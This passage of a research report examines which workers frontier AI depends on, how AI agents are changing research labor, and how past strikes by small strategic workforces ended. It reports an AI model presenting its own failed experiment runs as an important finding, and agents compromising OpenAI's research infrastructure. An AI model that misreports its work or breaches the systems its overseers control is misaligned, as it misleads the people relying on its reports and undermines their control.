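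| 9 | Data center technicians and electricians | 71,000 electricians in Texas alone | Months for people from related trades, years for a new electrician | Thousands of companies | Low to moderate |

The mirror makers are the closest equivalent to the glassworks' two melt masters. There are more than two mirror makers, but almost nobody outside their company can do the job.

The most debatable choice is to rank chipmaking engineers as harder to replace than the leaders of training runs, who are much rarer. But a developer needs only a few leaders and can look for them at a dozen other companies, while a single fab needs 780 to 990 engineers who know the same process. Hatch and Dyer found that experienced outsiders slowed learning, which suggests that TSMC could not simply hire these engineers from Samsung or Intel.

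China's experience may exaggerate these differences, because its chip industry also lacks equipment and suppliers that new staff at an existing company would inherit. If Zeiss's machines and records contain most of what the mirror makers know, Zeiss might recover in two or three years, and the mirror makers could be easier to replace than the chipmaking engineers.

The order would also change if only a few people left. Losing ten engineers would barely affect TSMC, but ten leaders of training runs could be half or even all of those at one company.

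## Is AI reducing the number of people it needs?

Building a new frontier model takes roughly 70 to 130 people if they work the way OpenAI's staff did on GPT-4, when people wrote nearly all the code. AI now writes more than 90% of Anthropic's code, according to The Decoder. The same amount of research probably takes far fewer people than it did in 2023. But AI companies have used the time saved to do more research, and they are still hiring.

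### What agents do for researchers

The most detailed public figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers the company's use of coding agents (AI systems that write, run and correct code). Until June, the agents in its research organization ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. This measures running time, so a day an agent spends on a failed attempt counts as much as a day spent on a successful one.

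By then the median researcher used more than $600 of agent computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, read the earlier figures off OpenAI's chart: about $50 in April and $150 in June. He guessed that the steep rise in late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. In October, Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* described the recent trend. That pace can't last long, because after another year of monthly doubling from $600, the median researcher would use almost $2.5 million a day.

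For now, the agents are cheap compared with the people who direct them. At $600 a day, they cost about $150,000 over 250 working days, a small fraction of what a leading researcher earns.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, the agents were also giving much more technical help and monitoring many more training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny part of their work. Several support teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Fewer researchers came in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. The agents replaced that task, but the team's members apparently kept their jobs and now spend the time improving OpenAI's systems.

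### How much faster research goes

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams about how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code into its systems per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without regard to quality.

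There is also good reason to doubt the March poll, which asked people to imagine doing their jobs without AI. Earlier research by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that people answer such questions inaccurately. METR (2026) raised this problem when it reviewed a different staff survey, which Anthropic had used in a February risk report. METR thought that survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly for this reason and partly because the sample was small.

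METR later made its own estimate that Anthropic's pace of development had doubled (Linford, 2026, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*). This is probably the better measure, because it measures the company's progress rather than each person's output. But most of the evidence is redacted, so outsiders can't check it.

The two estimates are compatible. Suppose AI makes people four times as fast at two thirds of the work and no faster at the rest, such as waiting for an experiment to finish. The whole then goes

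1 / (1/3 + (2/3)/4) = 2

times as fast. OpenAI expects the same kind of limit. It says the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks, and that a shortage of computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks disappear.

OpenAI's agents still need a lot of help with long tasks. The company reported in September that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarizes new results that OpenAI published in November. The agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model for users. They have done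 much better at writing kernels, where a computer can test every attempt.

Agents may therefore take over much of the monitoring of a training run before they replace the engineers who serve the model to users. But with a success rate of 79%, a person still has to review every check unless the agent can tell which ones it got wrong.

### Why the companies keep hiring

Anthropic tripled its staff in the year to October 2026, and OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 to 8,000 people during 2026. This growth needs explaining if AI can do so much of the work.

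One explanation is that AI does many tasks almost well enough. Epoch AI tested this in October by giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, so a manager who relied on its report would have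 been worse off than with no report.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of six models, including the two newest, met the standard on any task. This makes the models look slightly worse than they are, because Epoch AI had already dropped a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually got right and that Epoch AI now partly automates. Epoch AI was still hiring in October, including for research and design.

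The other explanation is that a company can use AI to produce more with the same staff. Suppose 100 people do some work, and AI takes over a share *a* of it. Checking a task that AI has done takes a fraction *c* of the time a person would need to do it. If the company wants *g* times its original output, it needs

staff = 100 × *g* × ((1 − *a*) + *ac*)

| | Same output | Ten times the output |
|---|---|---|
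| People do everything | 100 | 1,000 |
| AI does 90%, and nobody checks it | 10 | 100 |
| AI does 90%, and checking takes a tenth of the time | 19 | 190 |

If AI does nine-tenths of the work at a 100-person company and output stays the same, the company can cut 90 jobs, or 81 if people check the AI's work. If output grows tenfold, it needs all 100 people, or nearly twice as many with checking. Because people still do a tenth of the work, a staff of 100 can't raise output more than tenfold, however fast the AI becomes.

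Anthropic's recent history looks more like the right-hand column. Its revenue per employee rose nearly fivefold in a year, even though its staff roughly tripled. Revenue is a poor measure of research, and AI is only one reason revenue grew, but a company can evidently need much less labor per dollar of revenue and still hire quickly.

Anthropic also has more computing power for its staff to direct. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. That is about $7.5 million a year for each employee, up from $1.4 million in 2023. At that level of spending, even a small improvement in how well staff use the computers can cover the cost of another researcher.

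### A smaller crew for one training run

A single training run is closer to the left-hand column because its output is more or less fixed. The estimate of 68 to 128 people for a new model includes 10 to 15 who watch the run and 58 to 113 who do everything else. If AI makes the second group four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff believe, 15 to 28 people could do that group's work. Watching the run still takes at least five people, even if agents do most of the checking, for a total of 20 to 33.

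If the true gain is only twofold, the crew is 34 to 62 people. Either figure could be too low, because a small team may not have someone who understands each of the many specialties involved. Companies also tend to make each new model more ambitious than the last, so their actual teams may not shrink. Still, a company that only wanted to complete one run could probably do it with a quarter to half of the people it would have needed in 2023.

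That crew would depend on AI in a way that GPT-4's crew did not. If the agents became unavailable, the 20 people could not quickly take over the work of 70.

### Work that needs hands

The same agents can't replace a pump or connect a cable. Fabs have automated much of their routine physical work, which leaves technicians with irregular jobs, such as opening a vacuum chamber, finding a leak or fitting a part that has worn unevenly. A robot would need to learn these jobs separately for many types of machine, and a mistake could damage very expensive equipment.

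Automation may partly explain why TSMC is adding technicians much more slowly than engineers, but the company was also preparing new processes, which take a lot of engineering. In a fab with 2,000 employees, robots that did half of the technicians' work would replace about 275 people, and AI that did half of the engineers' work would replace 390 to 495. Engineers spend much of their day interpreting measurements and planning experiments on a screen, so AI may change work in a fab's offices sooner than in its cleanroom. The obstacle to automating engineers' work is their tacit knowledge, which AI can't learn from records if nobody has written it down.

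Data centers are easier for robots because so much of the equipment is identical. Robots have fetched backup tapes in them for decades. A server is heavier than a tape and is connected to cables and, at AI sites, cooling pipes, but a robot that could replace one server could replace thousands. If robots did 80% of the hardware repairs at Abilene, the site would need three hardware technicians on duty at a time instead of 12. It would employ 15 of them rather than 60, and its estimated staff would fall from 270 to 225. The electrical and cooling technicians would remain, because electrical and cooling faults are rarer and more varied.

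Construction will probably be harder to automate than either, because a building site changes every day. Electricians have to work in spaces that other trades have just finished, often around mistakes that aren't on the drawings.

Here, too, growth can outpace the savings. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000, while the computing power shipped doubled, according to Epoch AI. The same amount of computing power therefore required about 17% fewer chips to install and repair. But there were far more chips in total, and people had to build data centers for them.

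### Directing and checking

So far, AI companies still need people, but the work they need them for is changing. Anthropic says its engineers now direct Claude and review its code instead of writing the code themselves. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a model.

AI might eventually do the checking as well, but it isn't very good at it yet. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. They also tended to stick with their first attempt and were poor at picking out the most important findings. A model with these weaknesses can't be the only judge of another model's research.

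Agents can also create work for people. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its newest models for two weeks while staff strengthened the controls. As companies run more agents, they will probably need more people who can recognize and stop this kind of problem.

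Directing and checking the agents will likely take fewer people than doing the work did, and those people will likely be harder to replace. They need to know enough to notice when a plausible result is wrong, which usually takes experience. Anthropic is already hiring a much smaller share of junior technical staff than in 2025. If other companies do the same, fewer people will learn the work by doing it, and there could eventually be fewer experienced reviewers.

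Both companies hope to go much further. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the core business plan in Anthropic's filing is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI. He says the company also claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The plan is not evidence that Anthropic will succeed.

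In the most extreme scenario that Anthropic describes, AI develops its successors by itself, limited only by the supply of computing power. An AI company might then need very few researchers, but it would still need chips and the mirrors used to print them. The people who make those mirrors are probably the hardest to replace in the supply chain, and much of their skill is in a form that today's coding agents can't use. Automating research could therefore make frontier AI more dependent on Zeiss and ASML, at least until robots and records of that skill improve.

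## What would stop, and how soon, if these people stopped work?

If everyone who makes mirrors for EUV machines stopped work, chatbot users probably wouldn't notice for years, but they might notice within days if everyone at a large data center stopped. Finished model weights and installed accelerators keep working without the people who made them, so losing the workers who are hardest to replace often doesn't have the quickest effect.

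A stoppage can affect the use of existing models, the training of new ones, or the supply of additional chips. The estimates below assume that everyone in a group stops work at once, nobody replaces them, and nobody damages anything before leaving.

| Who stops work | What suffers first | Time until a serious effect |
|---|---|---|
| Data center staff | Existing models and training | Days to weeks |
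| Engineers who serve models to users | Existing models | Days to weeks |
| People watching a training run | That run | Up to about three weeks |
| Researchers | The next model | 3–6 months |
| Fab workers | Supply of chips | Hours at the fab, 1–4 months at data centers |
| EUV service engineers | Supply of chips | 2–8 months at data centers |
| CUDA maintainers | Software for the next chips | 6–12 months |
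| Accelerator designers | The next generation of chips | 1–2 years |
| EUV mirror makers | Growth in the supply of chips | 1–3 years |

Most of these figures are rough judgments. A data center has spare power and cooling equipment, so the first breakdown usually does little harm. If nobody repairs it, a second breakdown may shut down a building. The software that serves a model can move work away from a broken server, but eventually a disk fills up or a security certificate expires, and an engineer has to fix it.

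There is better evidence for training runs. Meta had to restart its OPT-175B run more than 105 times, or about once every 14 hours, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*. Without anyone to restart it, that run would probably have stopped within a day. The Llama 3 run needed significant manual intervention only three times in 54 days, so it might have lasted 18 days on average unattended. Meta could have resumed either run later from a checkpoint.

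If all the researchers at a leading company stopped work, DeepSeek would catch up in about the time it now lags behind the frontier, so that lag is the estimate for researchers.

Chips take so long to make that a stoppage at a fab would affect data centers only after a delay. High-bandwidth memory takes more than two quarters from starting a wafer to finishing the product, according to TechPowerUp's *HBM3 Initially Exclusively Supplied by SK Hynix*. If a memory maker stopped starting new wafers but finished those in progress, its customers could receive deliveries for another six months. In a walkout, the half-finished wafers would stay unfinished, and customers would get only what had already left the fab. A stoppage by the mirror makers would take even longer to have an effect, because ASML would first use up its stock of optics.

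### How fast the installed chips would disappear

Once new accelerators stop arriving, the installed ones gradually fail. If a share *r* fails each year and nobody replaces them, the share left after *t* years is

(1 − *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>

If 9% of the chips fail each year, 83% remain after two years (0.91<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.83). TrendForce relayed the 9% estimate, which is based on Meta's Llama 3 training run. Meta attributed 220 interruptions over 54 days to the run's 16,384 chips or their memory, a rate of 1.3%, or about 9% a year.

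But a reset or repair may bring a chip back after an interruption. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, an anonymous analysis, puts permanent losses at about 4% a year. One of its checks uses the Delta supercomputer, where eight of 608 H100 chips suffered a permanent memory fault in 146 days, or 3.3% a year for this one kind of fault.

Others think the chips wear out much faster. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* quotes an unnamed Google architect who said heavily used chips would last one to two years, or three at most. If half failed within two years, the loss would be 29% a year. The architect's estimate is hard to reconcile with two company statements that the blogger Goedecke collected. Google says it has eight-year-old TPUs in full use, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced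 in 2020.

Companies have a financial reason to call their chips durable. A shorter life would immediately reduce their reported profits, according to Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem*. Newer chips may also be less reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that memory errors occur about three times as often on the H100 as on the A100. Even so, a loss of 4% to 9% a year seems more likely than 29%.

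All of these rates apply only while technicians are still repairing what they can. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failures of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, and that many of these failures needed repair by the vendor. If nobody repaired anything, the loss might be closer to IBM's failure rates.

| Loss rate | Left after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
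| 4% a year | 96% | 92% | 82% |
| 9% a year | 91% | 83% | 62% |
| 29% a year | 71% | 50% | 18% |
| 2% a month, without repairs | 78% | 62% | 30% |
| 5% a month, without repairs | 54% | 29% | 5% |

Some of the surviving chips would be unusable at any given time. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) used two and a half years of errors on the Delta supercomputer to project that larger systems would need 5% to 20% spare capacity to handle failures.

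Still, a company could keep its service running for a long time without new chips. If it had been using half its chips for training, it could stop training and use them all to serve users. At a loss of 9% a year, it could meet the same demand for a little over seven years, until half the chips were gone. Without technicians, it would lose 5% a month and could meet that demand for about 13 months.

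### Falling behind

In those seven years, the company's models would become badly out of date. Suppose two rivals start with the same computing power. One gets no new chips and loses 9% of its old ones each year, while the other doubles its computing power each year. After two years, the first has 21% as much computing power as the second (0.83 / 4). If none of its chips had failed, it would have 25%. Nearly all of the gap comes from the rival's growth, and a higher loss rate would make little difference to this.

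Doubling is slow by recent standards. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI's capacity, measured by power consumption, will more than double during 2026. That measure leaves out improvements in the chips, and Nvidia's GB200 runs models four to five times as fast as the H100, according to Princeton CITP. An old chip can also become too expensive to use while it still works. According to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), a chip is worth almost nothing once its electricity and cooling cost more than its output would sell for. A government that used AI for surveillance wouldn't need to make a profit and could keep such chips running much longer.

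How far a company falls behind also depends on whether its rivals can keep working. If the researchers at one company stopped work, its rivals would overtake it within months. If all of TSMC's fabs stopped, the rivals would run short of chips too, and everyone's existing accelerators would become more valuable. A company might therefore give in sooner to its own researchers than to a stoppage that hurt its competitors equally.

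### Twitter with a fifth of its staff

Twitter gives some idea of how long an online service can run with few people. It had 7,500 employees when Elon Musk took over in October 2022 and fewer than 2,000 four months later, according to *‘Sometimes things break’*, a New York Times report reprinted by Jordan News. Fewer than 550 of those who remained in March were full-time engineers, according to Platformer's *How a single engineer brought down Twitter on Monday*. In April 2023, Musk told the BBC that the number of employees had fallen from about 8,000 to 1,500 (Durbin, Jackson and colleagues, 2023).

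The service kept running, but it became less reliable. Twitter had at least four widespread outages in February 2023, compared with nine in all of 2022, so the monthly rate had risen more than fivefold. Reporters traced three of that winter's outages to something an employee did:

- On February 8, many people couldn't post because a worker had deleted data from an internal service that prevents spam. Engineers took several hours to find the problem and restore a backup. The team that could have fixed it had left in November, according to Prakash (2023), in *Twitter’s Wednesday outage was reportedly because an employee accidentally deleted data*.
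- A week later, an engineer released a change to a large share of users at once, instead of testing it on a few first.
- On March 6, links and images stopped working after a faulty configuration change by the only reliability engineer on a major project. The repair took all morning.

These mistakes suggest that a service may be safer for a while if nobody changes it. According to Data Center Dynamics, an internal email in February called for a pause in several changes to Twitter's data centers and cloud services, and the site stayed up during the Super Bowl. So if all the engineers who serve an AI model stopped work, the model might keep running for more than a few days. But nobody would fix the first serious fault, whereas Twitter's remaining engineers fixed every serious fault within hours.

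Other work got worse, though the site stayed up. *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, gives the company's own figures. The company had cut its safety engineers by 80% and the moderators it employed directly by 52%. Its median response to reports of hateful posts became 20% slower, and to reports of hateful direct messages 75% slower.

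Twitter evidently needed no more than about 1,500 people, a fifth of its former staff, to run a worse service. But as with ASML's job cuts, managers chose who stayed, which they couldn't do in a strike. Musk's associates had screened the staff for technical ability, and he promised large stock awards to those who remained. Even so, *Elon Musk says ‘babies got thrown out with the bathwater’* (Pringle, 2023) reports that he later said some of the people fired should have stayed. An AI company would also have less room for error than Twitter if it had to keep training new models.

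### Chinese fabs without American engineers

In October 2022, the US government barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a license. The rules covered factories that made NAND flash chips with 128 or more layers. NAND flash is the memory that stores data in phones and solid-state drives, and China's leading producer of it, Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), was one of the main targets.

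Within about a week, the American toolmakers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research had begun or were preparing to withdraw staff from YMTC, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. Evertiq reported that Americans who worked directly for YMTC and for CXMT, another Chinese memory maker, resigned one after another. In December, the US government also put YMTC on its Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell it.

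At first, it looked as if YMTC might not survive. In *YMTC Could Abandon Market for 3D NAND Flash by 2024* (2022), TrendForce cut its forecast for the company's 2023 output from 60% growth to a 7% decline. Early in 2023, YMTC was laying off up to a tenth of its staff, according to Cao and Pan's *Top Chinese memory chip maker YMTC said to be laying off*. Tom's Hardware, citing an analysis by TechInsights, reported that foreign toolmakers had stopped all servicing of the machines at YMTC's Wuhan site, so the company had to take engineers away from research to adjust them.

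But YMTC's fab kept running. State-backed investors put in $7 billion, and YMTC worked with Chinese suppliers to copy parts for its Lam machines, according to South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. By September 2024, Chinese toolmakers were handling more of its major production steps, though it still relied on key machines from ASML and Lam (TechNode, 2024). YMTC made its first profit that year, according to KrASIA's *YMTC parent seeks USD 4.9 billion Shanghai IPO on AI memory boom*. Its third Wuhan fab uses more than 50% Chinese equipment, but Tom's Hardware notes that it still needs imported lithography machines.

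By the second quarter of 2026, YMTC had the third-largest share of the world's NAND shipments, at 16.5% (Kwon, 2026, *中 YMTC, IPO로 삼성·SK 추격 가속…낸드 출하량 세계 3위*). It ranked fifth by revenue because it sold relatively few of the more valuable products for businesses. TrendForce's forecast that YMTC might leave the market was badly wrong. CXMT also recovered and raised $8.6 billion in a share sale in July 2026.

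The withdrawal was never complete. Fuller (2023), who studies Chinese technology policy at Copenhagen Business School, found that the US government had licensed sales to most Chinese chipmakers quite freely, though it was stricter with YMTC. SMIC, the foundry, got spare parts for its most advanced fab through other companies, some of which it probably owned. According to SemiAnalysis, Lam could still legally sell certain machines from its factory in Malaysia to advanced Chinese fabs if no Americans helped make, sell, install or service them. Tom's Hardware reports that the three American toolmakers took in $19 billion from China in their 2025 financial years.

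Fuller expected strict licensing and a lack of servicing to eventually push SMIC back from 7nm chips to 14nm. SMIC still had a 7nm line in 2026, but the licensing had not been strict enough to test his forecast. Equipment controls still limit China's capacity for advanced chips, according to a TrendForce analyst quoted by Electronics360.

YMTC's recovery suggests that a fab can survive losing its outside service engineers if its own engineers take over and it has several years and a lot of money. EUV machines would be harder to maintain than anything at YMTC, whose chips don't need the most advanced lithography. Most of YMTC's own workforce also stayed and wanted the company to survive, so its recovery doesn't show how a fab would cope if its own engineers refused to work.

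### TSMC after an earthquake

On April 3, 2024, a magnitude 7.2 earthquake, Taiwan's strongest in 25 years, triggered safety procedures that interrupted production at TSMC's fabs. Staff restored more than 70% of the machines within ten hours and all of them by the end of the third day, according to TSMC's *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024). TrendForce's *After Taiwan’s Strong Earthquake, Latest Recovery Progress of Major Foundries* (2024) describes repair crews at Taiwan's chipmakers working around the clock through a holiday.

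TSMC's engineers had trained for earthquakes in regular drills. They were also lucky that the fabs kept their power, the buildings were sound, and the EUV machines were unharmed. TSMC still had to scrap some unfinished wafers that its staff couldn't save. Its loss after insurance was about NT$3 billion, according to its *2024 Annual Report*, or roughly half a percent of a quarter's revenue. A weaker earthquake in January 2025, followed by several aftershocks, cost it NT$5.3 billion.

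A walkout without an orderly shutdown could begin in much the same way, with idle machines and spoiled wafers, but nobody would be there to restart the machines. If the workers returned after a few days, they could probably get the fabs running again within a few more. TSMC expected to make up most of its lost production in the same quarter, so AI companies might hardly notice such a short strike.

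A strike of several months would be very different. TSMC had about 90 days of inventory in early 2024, but much of it was presumably unfinished wafers, which data centers can't use. Restarting would also take longer, because engineers would have to check and adjust thousands of machines that had stood idle.

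## When have strikes by small strategic workforces prevailed, and when were they broken?

TSMC's fabs have never all stopped for months, so the best evidence of how such a conflict might end comes from other industries. Small workforces have sometimes stopped work that a whole country needed, with very different results. In May 1974, a few hundred power station workers helped bring down the government of Northern Ireland in two weeks. In August 1981, about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike, and President Ronald Reagan fired most of them two days later.

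### Scarce skills and a place in production

Silver (2003), in *Forces of Labor*, separates several sources of workers' power, building on a distinction by the sociologist Erik Olin Wright. Workers have associational power when they act through organizations such as unions and political parties. They have structural power because of where they are in the economy, and this can take two forms:

- Marketplace bargaining power comes from a tight labor market. Workers have it if their skills are scarce, if unemployment is low, or if they can live without wages.
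- Workplace bargaining power comes from a strategic place in production, where a small stoppage can halt much more than the strikers' own work. A railway strike, for example, can idle factories that rely on parts arriving just in time.

A group can have either kind without the other. The historian John Womack gives the example of janitors in a high-rise office building. Their skills are not especially scarce, but the building soon becomes unusable without them. *In Search of Worker Strategy* (Moody, 2023) traces this idea to John Dunlop, an American labor expert who dealt with wildcat strikes for the government during the Second World War. Dunlop wrote in 1949 that strategic workers have power "by virtue of location and position in the productive process", which he distinguished from skill.

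The Italian sociologist Luca Perrone called this positional power. In *Positional Power and Propensity to Strike* (1983) and a related article, he tried to measure it with input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. A stoppage should do the most damage in an industry that supplies many others. According to Moody, Perrone found that positional power had some effect on wages but little on how often workers went on strike. Moody suggests that the threat of a strike may have been enough to raise their pay.

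### Why coal gave workers more power than oil

Coal miners used to have a great deal of positional power. In *Carbon democracy*, Mitchell (2009) argues that they had it because so much energy moved through so few channels. By the late 19th century, factories, trains and cities in the industrial countries depended on coal that traveled from the pit by rail or canal, often through a port. Miners, railway workers and dockers could each stop it. Miners also worked in pairs underground with little supervision, and fought to keep that independence. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners struck about three times as often as the average worker in a major industry. Mitchell thinks fear of such strikes helped persuade owners and politicians to accept welfare programs and votes for all.

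Strikers find it harder to stop the supply of oil than coal. Oil needs fewer workers for the same amount of energy, and they work above ground, where managers can watch them. Pipelines and pumps replace many of the railway workers. A tanker can change its destination at sea, so customers can often get oil from another country when one field stops. Mitchell compares the coal network to a tree with a single trunk and the oil network to an electrical grid, which can send energy around a blockage. American planners promoted Europe's switch from coal to oil after the Second World War partly to weaken the miners.

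Oil still had choke points, but holding one was not always enough. In 1948, workers shut down K3, a pumping station where Iraq's main pipeline split in two. K3 also supplied the fuel for other pumping stations, and the strikers let none of it out. After two weeks, the company surrounded the station with machine guns and armored cars and cut off the strikers' food. The strikers set out to march 250 kilometers to Baghdad, but the police trapped them on the way. The authorities sent the workers back to K3 and imprisoned the leaders.

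Positional power can therefore fail either because customers find a way around the stoppage or because the authorities force the strikers back to work. Mitchell is convincing about the first, but he explains less about why force works in some strikes and not in others.

### The miners' victories of 1972 and 1974

British miners went on strike on January 9, 1972. They wanted pay rises of 35% to 47%, far above the government's informal limit (Phillips, 2006, *The 1972 Miners' Strike*). Their union, the National Union of Mineworkers (NUM), had 280,000 members, nearly the whole workforce. Although 44% of them had voted against striking, almost all took part.

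The miners seemed to be in a weak position. Coal's share of Britain's energy had fallen from 73.7% in 1960 to 46.6% in 1970, and the industry had lost almost half its workers in eight years. The government had large stocks of coal, and officials expected the strike to last no more than three weeks.

But the miners picketed the power stations as well as the pits. Taylor's *National Coal Strike 1972* describes how they stopped deliveries of supplies, including the oil that stations used to light their furnaces. By February 9, Britain still had 6.1 million tons of coal, but only 3.8 million tons were usable, according to Hughes's *Governing in Hard Times* (2012). Pickets had put almost two fifths of the stock out of reach. The electricity board warned that three quarters of its power stations could almost come to a standstill within two weeks.

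Hughes blames much of this on the government. A state of emergency would have let it ration electricity and save coal, but ministers hesitated for almost two weeks because they feared provoking the miners and upsetting separate pay talks with the electricity workers. They declared the emergency on February 9. The next day, thousands of miners and local engineering workers forced the police to close the gates of a coke depot at Saltley in Birmingham. According to the socialist website Counterfire, 1.4 million people were out of work toward the end of the strike.

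The government appointed a judge, Lord Wilberforce, to lead an inquiry. He recommended a large pay rise, and the two sides reached an agreement on February 19. Hughes thinks an offer the miners rejected on February 10 would almost certainly have prevented the strike if the government had made it a few months earlier.

The miners began an overtime ban in November 1973, just after a war in the Middle East had sharply raised the price of oil, the main substitute for coal. To save electricity, the prime minister, Edward Heath, limited most businesses to three days of power a week from January. The miners voted by about four to one for a full strike, which began on February 10, 1974. Heath called an election over who governed Britain and narrowly lost, although his Conservatives won slightly more votes than Labour. The new Labour government quickly settled with the miners on generous terms.

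The miners' two wins in two years gave the Conservatives a strong reason to prepare for the next strike. The government set up a new emergency planning unit after 1972. Margaret Thatcher replaced Heath as party leader in 1975, and Hughes reports that the party was determined never to let the unions beat it again.

### The same union in 1984

Thatcher's government gave in to the miners before it beat them. In February 1981, somebody leaked a list of pits that the state-owned Coal Board wanted to close, and some miners walked out. Coal stocks would not have lasted long in a national strike, so the government abandoned the closures within a week.

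The government then began to build up coal stocks at the power stations. *A War of Position?* (Vinen, 2019) uses government records to examine these preparations. The energy secretary, Nigel Lawson, appointed a new head of the electricity board who was willing to pay for storing the coal. Ministers were generous to railway workers, steelworkers and electricians, who might otherwise have helped the miners. They also supported a new coalfield in the Midlands, where miners were less militant.

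Vinen rejects the common view that Thatcher followed a master plan. At first, officials hoped that the coal stocks would deter a strike. Even in 1984, they thought they could hold out for little more than six months. They also assumed that a strike would follow a national ballot and that every miner would obey the result.

The strike began on March 12, 1984, over new pit closures, and lasted almost a year. About three quarters of the miners nationally went on strike at first. The NUM did not hold a national ballot, and most of the 32,000 miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. Some of the miners who kept working sued the union, and courts ruled that the strike was unlawful in several areas. When the union disobeyed, a court fined it £200,000 and later ordered the seizure of its assets.

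The working miners helped the government only if their coal could leave the pits. *Lessons of the 1984-85 Miners Strike* (Turnbull 1985), a secret note by Thatcher's private secretary, describes March 14 as possibly the key moment. The head of the Coal Board, who was visiting Thatcher about something else, mentioned that pickets were violently preventing miners in Nottinghamshire from getting to work. Thatcher pressed the home secretary, who pressed the police, and the police kept the pits open.

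The electricity board also burned much more oil. It raised the amount in steps from March 28 and reached the maximum on April 18. The combined effect of stocks, oil and working miners was larger than it may seem. If a country has a stock *S* of coal and normally burns *B* a week, while oil replaces *O* and working pits supply *W*, the stock lasts

*T* = *S* / (*B* − *O* − *W*)

weeks. Suppose that power stations start with 27 million tons, close to a target that ministers discussed in 1981, and normally burn 1.5 million a week. The other figures are round numbers chosen for illustration.

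| Situation | Taken from stock each week | Stock lasts |
|---|---|---|
| All miners strike, and no extra oil is available | 1.5 million tons | 18 weeks |
| Oil replaces a third of the coal | 1 million tons | 27 weeks |
| Working miners supply another third | 0.5 million tons | 54 weeks |

The 27 weeks in the middle row are close to the six months that officials expected. A third of the coal still came from working pits, so the stock lasted twice as long and outlasted the strike.

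The government still came close to losing. Turnbull mentions two dock strikes and a vote by the pit overseers, who were responsible for safety underground. In July 1984, with the dockers on strike, ministers considered using troops to move coal, according to ZNetwork's *Thatcher vs the miners*. In September, 82.5% of the overseers who voted supported a strike, which could have closed the working pits. Their union called the strike off on October 24, after 32 weeks of the miners' strike. In the example above, the power stations would have had 11 million tons of coal left by then, enough to last 11 weeks without the working pits, until early January. A union much smaller than the NUM might therefore have decided the outcome.

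On January 17, 1985, the electricity board met the highest demand in its history without power cuts. More miners returned to work each month, and by February 27 half of them were back. The NUM ended the strike in March without an agreement. Days later, according to Jones in *No gloating over Arthur Scargill's defeat*, the Coal Board expected to close 30 to 40 pits and cut 30,000 to 40,000 jobs within 18 months.

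| | 1972 | 1984–85 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | January | March |
| Main demand | Higher pay | No pit closures |
| Miners on strike | Almost all | About three quarters at first, half by the end |
| Coal stocks | Usable stocks low after a month | Enough for about six months without the working pits |
| Oil | Pickets blocked deliveries to power stations | Power stations burned as much as they could |
| Police | Closed the depot at Saltley | Kept working pits open |
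| Other unions | Widely respected the picket lines | Steelworkers kept working, and the overseers settled |

The NUM, its industry and the governing party were the same in both strikes, so a change in any of these can't explain why the outcomes differed. In 1984 the miners were still important to production and far too numerous to replace. They lost mainly because the government had prepared and a large minority of them kept working. The comparison can't separate these two causes, because the coal stocks gave the working miners time to make a difference. The union's demand had also changed, from higher pay to stopping pit closures. The government could settle a pay dispute with money, but giving up the closures would have meant abandoning its plans for the industry.

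### Power stations in Northern Ireland

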